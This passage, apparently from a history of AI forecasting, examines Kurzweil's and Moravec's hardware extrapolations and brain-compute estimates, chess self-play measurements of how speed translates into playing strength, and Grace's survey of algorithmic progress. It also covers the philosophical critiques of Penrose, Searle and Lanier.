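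Independent data support only part of the bend. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, then average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling about every 19 months. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. A smooth curve drawn through a flat stretch and then a steep straight line can look like steady acceleration. Kurzweil was right that growth had sped up, and Nordhaus's later work found another acceleration after 1980, but two changes of pace don't establish that growth will keep accelerating for the next hundred years.

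### The feedback model

Kurzweil had an explanation for the curve, which he set out most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people gain knowledge faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

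dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

and V grows in proportion. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂), and it makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. To get the bend, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

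He describes the starting equations as observations, but they are assumptions. Nobody has a unit for W, so nobody can check whether computing power is proportional to it. What he fitted to data is a separate formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula has the same general shape as the model, but its fit to past prices doesn't confirm the model's explanation. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century (20.40/6.00). In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing would also have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. Kurzweil put that spending at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, far too much for the era of census tabulators. He could fix this by assuming that extra spending brings diminishing returns,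 but the model would then need another adjustable constant.

Kurzweil also considered equations that reach infinity at a definite date, such as dW/dt = W², but set them aside because infinite knowledge seemed implausible in a world of finite matter and energy. His singularity is therefore a period of extremely fast growth, whereas Yudkowsky's series becomes infinite.

### Working the formula

For the year 2000, 3.4 is raised to the power of 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6.00 × 3.4 − 11.00 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, the exponent of 10 is 6.00 × 3.4^1.23 − 11.00, or about 16. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the curve in each year.

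| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 0.7 |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure at the time. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2023. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and gave 10¹⁹ for one that models every neuron in detail. He kept the 2023 date because halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. He calculated that by 2049, $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion human brains.

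The shortening of the doubling time affects the later date much more. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2026 instead of 2023, but would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2066.

The chart also counts a different kind of calculation from 2000 onwards. For those years Kurzweil assumes neural-network calculations, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* does describe special hardware that already existed, a neural computer called the Ricoh RN100 that handled 128 million connections a second. But only the projected part of the line assumes this lower cost, which Kurzweil himself considered worth about six years.

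### Would a thousandfold error cost only nine years?

In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), published by the magazine Partisan Review, the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that this would hardly matter, because if his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, his forecast date would slip by nine years. A factor of a million would delay it by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. He lowered the last figure to about twenty-four in the 2001 essay.

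His formula bears this out. It reaches 10¹⁶ near the end of 2022 and 10¹⁹ in the middle of 2031. But if the doubling time is a constant T years, an error by a factor of k delays the crossing by

T × log₂ k years

and a thousandfold error amounts to almost exactly ten doublings.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay by Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
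|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 million | 16 years | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 24 years | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

Kurzweil's nine-year delay therefore depends on computing power doubling every ten or eleven months throughout the 2020s. At Nordhaus's average rate for 1940 to 2001, the delay is about sixteen years. A slower trend also postpones the original crossing. If computing power starts at the formula's value for 2000 and doubles every two years, it reaches 10¹⁶ in about 2044 and 10¹⁹ in about 2064.

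The argument still has some force, because a reader in 2000 who thought the brain was a thousand times more complex than Kurzweil's dates allowed had no good reason to dismiss the subject for the rest of the century. But it doesn't answer Vinge's worry that the trend itself might stop. A larger error requires the trend to last longer, and a billionfold error requires it to continue into the mid-2040s, with computing power by then doubling every eight months.

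It also covers only hardware, which Kurzweil called "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected engineers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries. His best evidence was a program by Lloyd Watts that located and identified sounds much as human hearing does. Such simulations needed about a thousandth of the computation the neurons could in theory perform. This suggests the brain estimate might be too high, though the program covers only part of one sense. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil repeatedly gave 2029 as the date for an AI that can do everything a person can, which leaves six years for the software after the hardware crossing.

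### Forty trillion dollars

Kurzweil presented the chart mainly as a promise, and partly as investment advice. The 2001 essay opens by telling readers that they will get $40 trillion for understanding it. He reasoned that investors expected steady growth but that growth would accelerate, so share prices ought to triple, adding $40 trillion to markets then worth $20 trillion. Some investors were receptive. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a visiting fund manager calls the chart "the most important graph" in the history of the technology business.

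In the essay, Kurzweil warned about engineered diseases and tiny robots that copy themselves without limit. He defended the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had raised similar alarms in 2000, against people who thought such things were a century away. But he opposed Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research and preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can reproduce in the wild.

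Kurzweil was much calmer about superhuman intelligence. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", but also that the singularity was "not a grave danger to be avoided". He expected people to merge with the machines, and he thought even machines that stayed separate would belong to human civilization because they would derive from human designs. But machines derived from human designs need not have any concern for people, and Kurzweil gave no argument that they would.

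## 1982 to 2013: attempts to measure what faster computers bought

By the time Kurzweil published his formula, chess programmers had spent about twenty years measuring how much better a program plays on a faster computer. Early forecasters therefore had some data on how more computing power leads to more capability, though people often assume they had none. Moravec used the chess results in his 1998 paper.

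### Belle plays itself

Chess suits this kind of measurement because players have numerical ratings and most strong programs work in the same basic way. They look at the available moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, then choose the line with the best outcome. A move by one side is called a ply. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips lines that cannot affect its choice. With that shortcut, a computer six times as fast can look about one ply further ahead.

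Gillogly's *The technology chess program* (1972) describes a deliberately simple program meant as a benchmark that would play better as computers improved. In 1978 Gillogly plotted playing strength against computing power on a logarithmic scale and called this a "technology curve". The same year, Monty Newborn compared the tournament results of different programs with the number of positions each examined in three minutes, though the programs that examined more positions may also have been better written.

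Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, avoided this problem by making one program play against itself. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a $17,000 chess machine whose special circuits could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In an experiment published in 1982, Thompson used versions of Belle that were identical except for how far ahead they looked. He played twenty games between each pair of versions one ply apart, from three plies against four up to seven against eight. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns.

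Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which only differences matter. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 246-point rating lead is expected to score 80 percent. Hsu and colleagues put the average tournament player at around 1500 and the best human players above 2700, so five or six extra plies of search covered most of the range of human skill.

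Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983, with 300 games in which every version from four to nine plies played every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and the results hinted that gains were shrinking from six plies onwards. Since an extra ply takes about six times the computing, and six is 2.58 doublings, the two experiments give

217 / 2.58 ≈ 84 and 246 / 2.58 ≈ 95

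rating points for each doubling of speed. This is a measured link between computing and capability, and it works well with a hardware chart. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling is worth about 90 points, a program that never changes should gain about 45 points a year. Thompson later recalled making a rough estimate from such figures that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

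### How good was the measurement?

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own machines, and Heinz collected the results.

| Published | Program | Games | Average gain in rating points | Signs of diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 246 per ply | None |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 217 per ply | Slight, from six plies |
| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 156 per doubling of search time | Slight, at long search times |
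| 1990 | Hitech and Lotech | 1,056 | 195 and 232 per ply | Possible, but no clear trend |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 109 per doubling of speed | None |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 120 | 228 per ply | Only in the deepest match |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | About 200 per ply | None |

Most of these matches were too short to show whether the gains were shrinking. The standard error of a score w from n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). If the deeper version of Belle scores 16 out of 20, the standard error is about 0.09, so its true average score could plausibly be anything from 62 to 98 percent, a gain of 90 to 640 rating points. Pooling all 100 games of the 1982 experiment narrows the range to roughly 165 to 345. Thompson had good evidence that searching deeper made Belle much stronger, but almost none about whether the eighth ply helped less than the fourth.

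By the late 1990s, nobody had settled whether searching deeper brought diminishing returns in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, wrote that extra plies brought shrinking benefits in Othello and checkers, while in chess the program that searched one ply deeper kept scoring about 80 percent. Heinz (2000), in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, reanalysed the published experiments for all three games and found that none established diminishing returns with confidence. He estimated that measuring the effect well would take at least 1,000 games per match, then ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a commercial chess program for home computers, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Returns did diminish. As search depth increased, the version that looked one ply further won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about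 the same.

### A forecast from the curve

Hsu and colleagues used the relation between speed and strength to forecast how well their next chess machine would play. As graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, they had built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions per second and performed at a rating above 2600. In 1990 they were designing a successor more than 1,000 times as fast. They wrote that if the relation held, at about 80 points for each of ten doublings in speed, the new machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record rating, and might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, but that the best players could prepare for its weaknesses.

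The successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. By then it had 480 special chips and examined 200 million positions per second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought, or eight doublings. Eight doublings should, by the 1990 reasoning, have put it about 340 rating points ahead of Kasparov, enough to score 5.3 out of 6. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimates its performance at about 2875, only 60 points above Kasparov's rating, and warns that six games are too few to take this figure seriously.

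The shortfall is still probably real, because a 340-point favourite would rarely do so badly. It also came after the team had improved more than Deep Blue's speed. Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses during the 1996 match, and Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team prioritised chess knowledge over speed. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same gaps in their knowledge, so self-play doesn't test what happens when a human finds those gaps.

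The curve still worked fairly well for forecasting. It correctly predicted that faster hardware would let the same general design beat the world champion, which Kasparov had denied, but the predicted date was five years too early. Excluding extensions, Deep Blue's search reached about 12 plies, close to Thompson's rough estimate.

### Moravec looks for the same link elsewhere

In his 1998 paper, Moravec claimed that AI in general improves as quickly as researchers get faster computers. His evidence came from robot vision, chess and the history of the computers AI researchers used.

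For vision, he extended the list that ran from following a white line at 1 MIPS to staying on a road at 100 MIPS. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of a robot's surroundings, and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter. Programs for the last task already existed and took about an hour at 10 MIPS. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute in under four seconds.

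Matching tasks to MIPS is a sound way to work out when a known program will run fast enough to be useful, and the prediction for 1,000 MIPS soon came true. By 2000, Moravec had a program that processed more than one camera view per second at that speed and built detailed three-dimensional maps. But the program also depended on methods his laboratory had found in 1992, which cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold, equivalent to between six and seven doublings of hardware speed. A list that matches tasks only to MIPS leaves out this contribution from software.

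Moravec also thought that faster machines changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, programmers tuned the best vision programs by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many possibilities that learning algorithms set its parameters better than people did. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way. Those of the late 1980s, which ran at about 10 MIPS, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while later programs running above 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's speech program Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings.

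### The long stall

Moravec's chart of the computers that AI researchers actually used is probably his most original contribution. It shows their power staying near 1 MIPS for thirty years, then rising to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. If computing power determines how fast AI improves, most of the field should have made little progress before 1990 and a lot afterwards. Chess, the main exception to the stall in computing power, should have improved throughout.

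Moravec described roughly that history. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The same run would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS. Chess ratings rose fairly steadily, from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997.

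This comparison is better evidence than a list of tasks because it includes a period without the suspected cause, faster computers. But it is only one comparison, and Moravec made it after seeing how each field had turned out. Cameras, memory and algorithms also improved in the 1990s, so the chart can't separate their effects from the effect of speed.

The chess series has a similar problem. Moravec credited the rise to some good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. Ten million is about 23 doublings, so a rise of 1,900 points comes to 82 points per doubling, almost the same as Thompson's result. This match leaves hardly any of the rise to be explained by the good ideas.

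### Deep Blue as a test of the brain estimate

Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his estimate that the brain's computing power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, so it was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. If so, the fact that the two players were nearly equal supports the estimate.

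Nobody had measured the 1/30 figure for Kasparov's efficiency at chess. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to evaluate each position. At that upper figure, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 8 million MIPS, and Kasparov's efficiency would have to be 1/12, which seems just as plausible. If the brain were instead worth 10 billion MIPS, the original estimate for Deep Blue would imply an efficiency of 1/3,000. That would also be hard to rule out, because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

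At most, the match suggests that the brain has at least as much computing power as Deep Blue, and even this depends on Deep Blue being an efficient program. By one later estimate, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. By Moravec's figures, home computers of that time ran at 10 to 30 MIPS. Kasparov would then have been using about one part in several million of his brainpower, and Moravec's argument gives no basis for choosing between this figure and 1/30.

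### Training in the factory

One passage in the 1998 paper has held up much better than the chess argument. Moravec observed that a program, unlike an animal, doesn't have to learn everything for itself, because one program can learn and then be copied. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, to turn large sets of training examples into settings for huge numbers of cheaper machines.

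AI companies now work much this way, which is why modern charts, such as the one OpenAI published in 2018, track training compute. Moravec didn't use the idea in his forecast. His date still depended on when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, even though he said the hard part would take place on a computer a thousand times more powerful.

### Hanson asks for a production function

The journal published comments on the paper along with Moravec's replies, and the best of them concern the measured link. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming "much more hopeful about AI timescales". But he also asked whose computers should count. This was a problem for the long-stall chart, because some AI researchers had access to much more than 1 MIPS before 1990, for instance on the Connection Machine, a computer with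 thousands of small processors.

Moravec replied that during a sabbatical in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, only twice the 20 MIPS he got from his desktop workstation. This is a good defence of the chart, but also a reason for caution about all such charts, because a computer's rated speed can be far higher than the speed a particular program achieves.

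Hanson also objected that the evidence came from an unrepresentative set of fields. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, so the improvements elsewhere don't show that faster computers would help with those problems.

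Moravec replied that McCarthy and other founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether the rule about hardware also applied to acquiring those terabytes. Moravec said only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances" and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. This did not answer Hanson's objection, since nobody had shown that programs would acquire general knowledge faster on better machines.

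A few days later Moravec offered a simple model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and that the workstation has 100 MIPS in the first year. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The last three rows of the table show what happens if the field fires researchers and divides the same hardware budget among those who remain.

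| Researchers | Hardware budget for each | Year in which hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Firing 99 percent of the field would gain only six years, because a hundredfold increase in spending per person is fewer than seven doublings. Moravec thought AI would need a lot of trial and error, some of it lucky, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary work in fourteen years.

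Hanson replied that the model was missing its most important part. Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields, and he wanted one for AI research. It can be written as F(M, N), the number of successful trials per year when N researchers have computers of M MIPS each. If AI needs S successful trials in total, it arrives in the year T when

F(M₁, N₁) + F(M₂, N₂) + … + F(M_T, N_T) = S

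Given F and S, one could work out the best research plan, and Hanson pointed out that this plan could be odd. If a million researchers could get through the trials a thousand times as fast as a thousand researchers, the sensible plan would be to stop all research, wait until computers are cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

Moravec's charts give values for M and his model supplies N, but he had no data for F. For the amount of trial and error, he offered only an upper limit from biology, that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". That limit is far too loose to give a date. Hanson wanted to believe the hardware forecasts, but he had identified what was missing from them more precisely than most of their critics did.

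### Sandberg doubts the retina

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg found the brain estimate fairly robust as an order of magnitude but questioned its use of the retina as a starting point. The retina is flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same volume.

Sandberg also preferred to scale up from the retina by the number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, whereas Moravec had multiplied by 100,000. A smaller multiplier lowers the brain estimate, so Sandberg was wrong to conclude from it that 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". His separate calculation from the cortex does give a higher figure. He assumed 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons each, with every column connected to 1 percent of the others, for a total of 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction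 per signal, that requires 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can use the same tissue and energy for one large neuron or two small ones, so it should get as much computation as possible from each unit of volume. He rejected counting signals because he thought the result of a computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". He conceded that his estimate could be wrong in either direction, and the exchange produced no way to find out which.

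The physicist Włodzisław Duch was less worried about the number than about the attention it got. He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but had achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, could achieve human intelligence. That's a fair reply to anyone who thinks scale is unimportant, but Duch had called speed a necessary condition.

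Sandberg's comments ended with a short question, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec didn't answer it.

### A billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft asked a similar question about data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested programs that choose between words people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Most language tasks require people to label the training examples, but for this one any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Banko and Brill used up to a billion words of training text, while researchers usually trained language programs on a million or less.

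Banko and Brill averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of text. The lines were still nearly straight at a billion words, so each tenfold increase in text kept adding about the same number of percentage points. None of the learning methods was close to its limit at the usual training size. They suggested that researchers reconsider how to divide time and money between improving algorithms and collecting text.

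This is closer to the way people now study AI than the chess experiments were, because the program improves by learning from more examples rather than by searching further with fixed rules. It also answers part of Hanson's objection, since language was one of the areas where researchers thought knowledge was the bottleneck, and the program acquired some of that knowledge from raw text. But Banko and Brill varied the amount of text, not the computing power. More text takes more computing to process, but their curves don't show how much accuracy improves with computing power. A straight line of this kind also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

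### Grace separates software from hardware

Fifteen years later, Katja Grace answered Sandberg's question systematically as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know how fast software might improve once AI systems could work on it themselves. Grace gathered records of past progress and reported in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware.

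The basic method was to subtract an estimate of what faster computers had contributed from total progress on a task. Where people had run old and new programs on the same machine, they could measure the gain from software directly. The table gives some of the main results. Mixed integer programming, in the last row, means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

| Task | Progress | Hardware's share |
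|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, with much uncertainty |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Large speedups in several fields | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since the hardware was the same |

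For chess, Grace had to address an awkward agreement between Thompson's experiments and the historical record. David Levy and Monty Newborn had argued that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware made possible. Grace objected that this would mean almost no software progress in eleven years. Later programs gave reason to doubt such slow progress, since on equal hardware one version of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the version that had led the field in 2006.

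Faster hardware also seems to have improved play by less by then. In 2008 the Swedish organization that rates chess programs moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer type of operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After allowing for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, while chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60. Both are well below the 84 to 95 points that Belle gained. In Go, a doubling still added about 100 points in the middle of the range, enough for a program to beat its half-speed copy about 65 percent of the time, but the gains there also shrank with each further doubling.

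If software adds 50 to 100 percent to the gains from hardware, as Grace found overall, a hardware chart shows only half to two-thirds of the progress. When hardware doubles every two years, the combined effect of hardware and software doubles every 12 to 16 months. A forecaster who used the chart alone would therefore expect success too late, even knowing exactly how much computing a task needed with existing programs. This correction would not apply to a forecaster who assumed that programs were already as good as the brain's.

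The evidence is uneven. Some of the physics and optimization examples came from people who picked them to advertise fast progress, and Grace warned that easily measured skills probably improve faster than the ones people care about. Part of the chess record came from Moravec's own chart, so it isn't an independent check on his data. MIT researcher Neil Thompson and his coauthor Sherry thought earlier claims relied on poor data or narrow problems, so their paper *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022) used a much broader sample of 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

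Grace's survey was weakest on machine learning. Percentage accuracy was improving ever more slowly in most areas, but a point gained near the top of a scale can represent much more progress than one gained lower down. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* later avoided this problem by holding accuracy fixed. The training compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, so algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months.

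### Why the curves didn't add up to a forecast of AI

The early charts had a measured link to capability in chess, established a decade and a half before Moravec's 1998 paper, but almost none to intelligence in general. Thompson's 90 points per doubling depends on the number of moves in a chess position and on how well a program can ignore bad ones. It can't be converted into miles driven without a mistake or words transcribed correctly. Grace's tasks likewise had separate units and separate rates of progress.

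Each program also did only one thing, Belle playing chess and Sphinx II recognizing speech, so a faster computer improved one skill at most. A curve for general capability would have required one kind of system that could attempt many tasks and got better at them as its computing power grew. Moravec knew of only one, the brain, and its size was fixed. He had a few scattered points at the insect end of his curve and used the brain as the other endpoint, which left a roughly 100,000-fold gap in computing power between the robots he could test and the people he wanted to compare them with.

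## 1988 to 2014: who rejected the charts, who accepted them, and why

Robin Hanson was one of the few critics who asked for data on how much progress in AI a given amount of computing would produce. Most widely read critics accepted that computers would keep getting faster, and some thought hardware might well match the brain within a few decades. In *The Singularity*, a conversation from about 2001, Kurzweil remarked that observers generally accepted his claims about hardware but doubted that anyone would have the software.

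### Can a computation be a mind?

When Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, he complained that Moravec had treated as settled the disputed assumption that all human thinking is computation, which Penrose called strong AI. If the assumption is true, a fast enough computer with the right program can think. Penrose described two alternatives. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does without being conscious of any of it. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought uses physical processes that no computer can simulate at any speed. He suspected that the physics behind consciousness, like some precisely defined mathematical procedures, is impossible to compute.

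In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer could do everything a human mind can. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose thought a human mathematician could still see its truth, so the mathematician couldn't be following such rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules govern their own brain.

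Penrose concluded that computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", however fast they became. The word "genuine" makes this claim hard to test. Programs now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Someone who shares Penrose's view can say that programs do all this without understanding, but that is close to Searle's position, and it allows machines to be very capable.

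Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted the hardware forecast for the sake of argument but said it was irrelevant to consciousness, because computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He imagined a man who has never heard of chess, locked in a room, who receives strings of symbols, looks up the replies in a rule book and passes them out. With a good enough book the man would win games without understanding chess, and Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. He thought a simulated brain was no more likely to be conscious than a perfect simulation of a stomach was to digest a pizza. He concluded that more computing power brings us "not one bit closer" to a conscious machine.

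In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system. Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does, and he argued that the room's understanding would likewise lie in the whole pattern of the program and its notes. Searle answered that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, the whole system can't either. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, pointed out how strange the room would have to be, estimating that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. At one step a second, that is about 1.6 trillion steps, or a sixtieth of what Moravec thought a brain does in a second. Our intuitions about a man with a rule book probably aren't much use at that scale.

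The dispute matters less for AI risk than its heated tone suggests, because Searle wasn't arguing that computers would fail at anything. He compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football without anyone being able to tackle it, and said such a robot would have no significance for human football. That's reasonable, but the robot would still matter to anyone who had to play against it. Penrose understood this. He wrote that if Searle was right, computers might overtake us even within Moravec's forty years, and consciousness on this planet would have surrendered to "insentient robots".

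### What is a computer equivalent to a spider?

Penrose also questioned the brain estimates. He thought Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for anyone who accepted strong AI, but that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do to rely much on an extrapolation from the retina. Moravec himself later called that step risky, so on this point they differed mainly over how much weight to give a rough number.

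Penrose also objected to the word "equivalence". Moravec had rated the robot control systems of the late 1980s as on a par with spiders, and Penrose said he would like to see a robot of a spider's size spin a web. A spider's nervous system, he argued, does a few specialized things very well. A general-purpose computer able to do all of them would be enormously superior to the spider, because it could also do scientific calculations far beyond any spider.

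Moravec could answer that he was comparing computing speed, and that he based his estimate for the retina on a job that eyes and programs both do. But Penrose's point is less reassuring if it is taken further, because it implies that a machine that matched people at what they do best would already be far ahead of them at arithmetic and memory. Moravec had expected much the same of his robots, and neither man's argument suggests that progress would naturally stop at human level.

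### Who would write the software?

The most common practical objection was that programmers wouldn't know what to do with so much computing power. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of Moravec's later book *Robot*, treated the hardware shortage as perhaps only temporary and called software the "more formidable obstacle". Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but no robot could move the pieces from square to square as a child can. Everyday reasoning was just as hard to program, because the most trivial inference may draw on background knowledge from anywhere in human culture. Programmers therefore had to confine each program to a narrow context, as in Holt's example of a medical program that would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle.

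The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought faster hardware was making software worse. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he described a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the new machine's added power. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, but his new, far faster laptop had to run overnight. Part of the reason is that when a task's running time grows with the square of the amount of data, a tenfold increase in both data and computer speed makes the task take ten times as long (10²/10). Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and programmers in a hurry were piling new code on top of old.

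This explains well why computers still felt slow, but it applies only to tasks that grow along with the hardware. The human brain isn't getting bigger, so matching its computing power is a fixed target. A program for a fixed job runs faster on a faster machine, as Moravec's mapping program did.

Lanier's stronger complaint was that software is brittle. He wrote that it "breaks before it bends" and requires "perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". That was true of programs that people wrote rule by rule. But Lanier admitted that speech recognition had improved, and it had done so largely by learning statistics from recordings. Programs that learned this way turned out to be more important than the brittleness he described.

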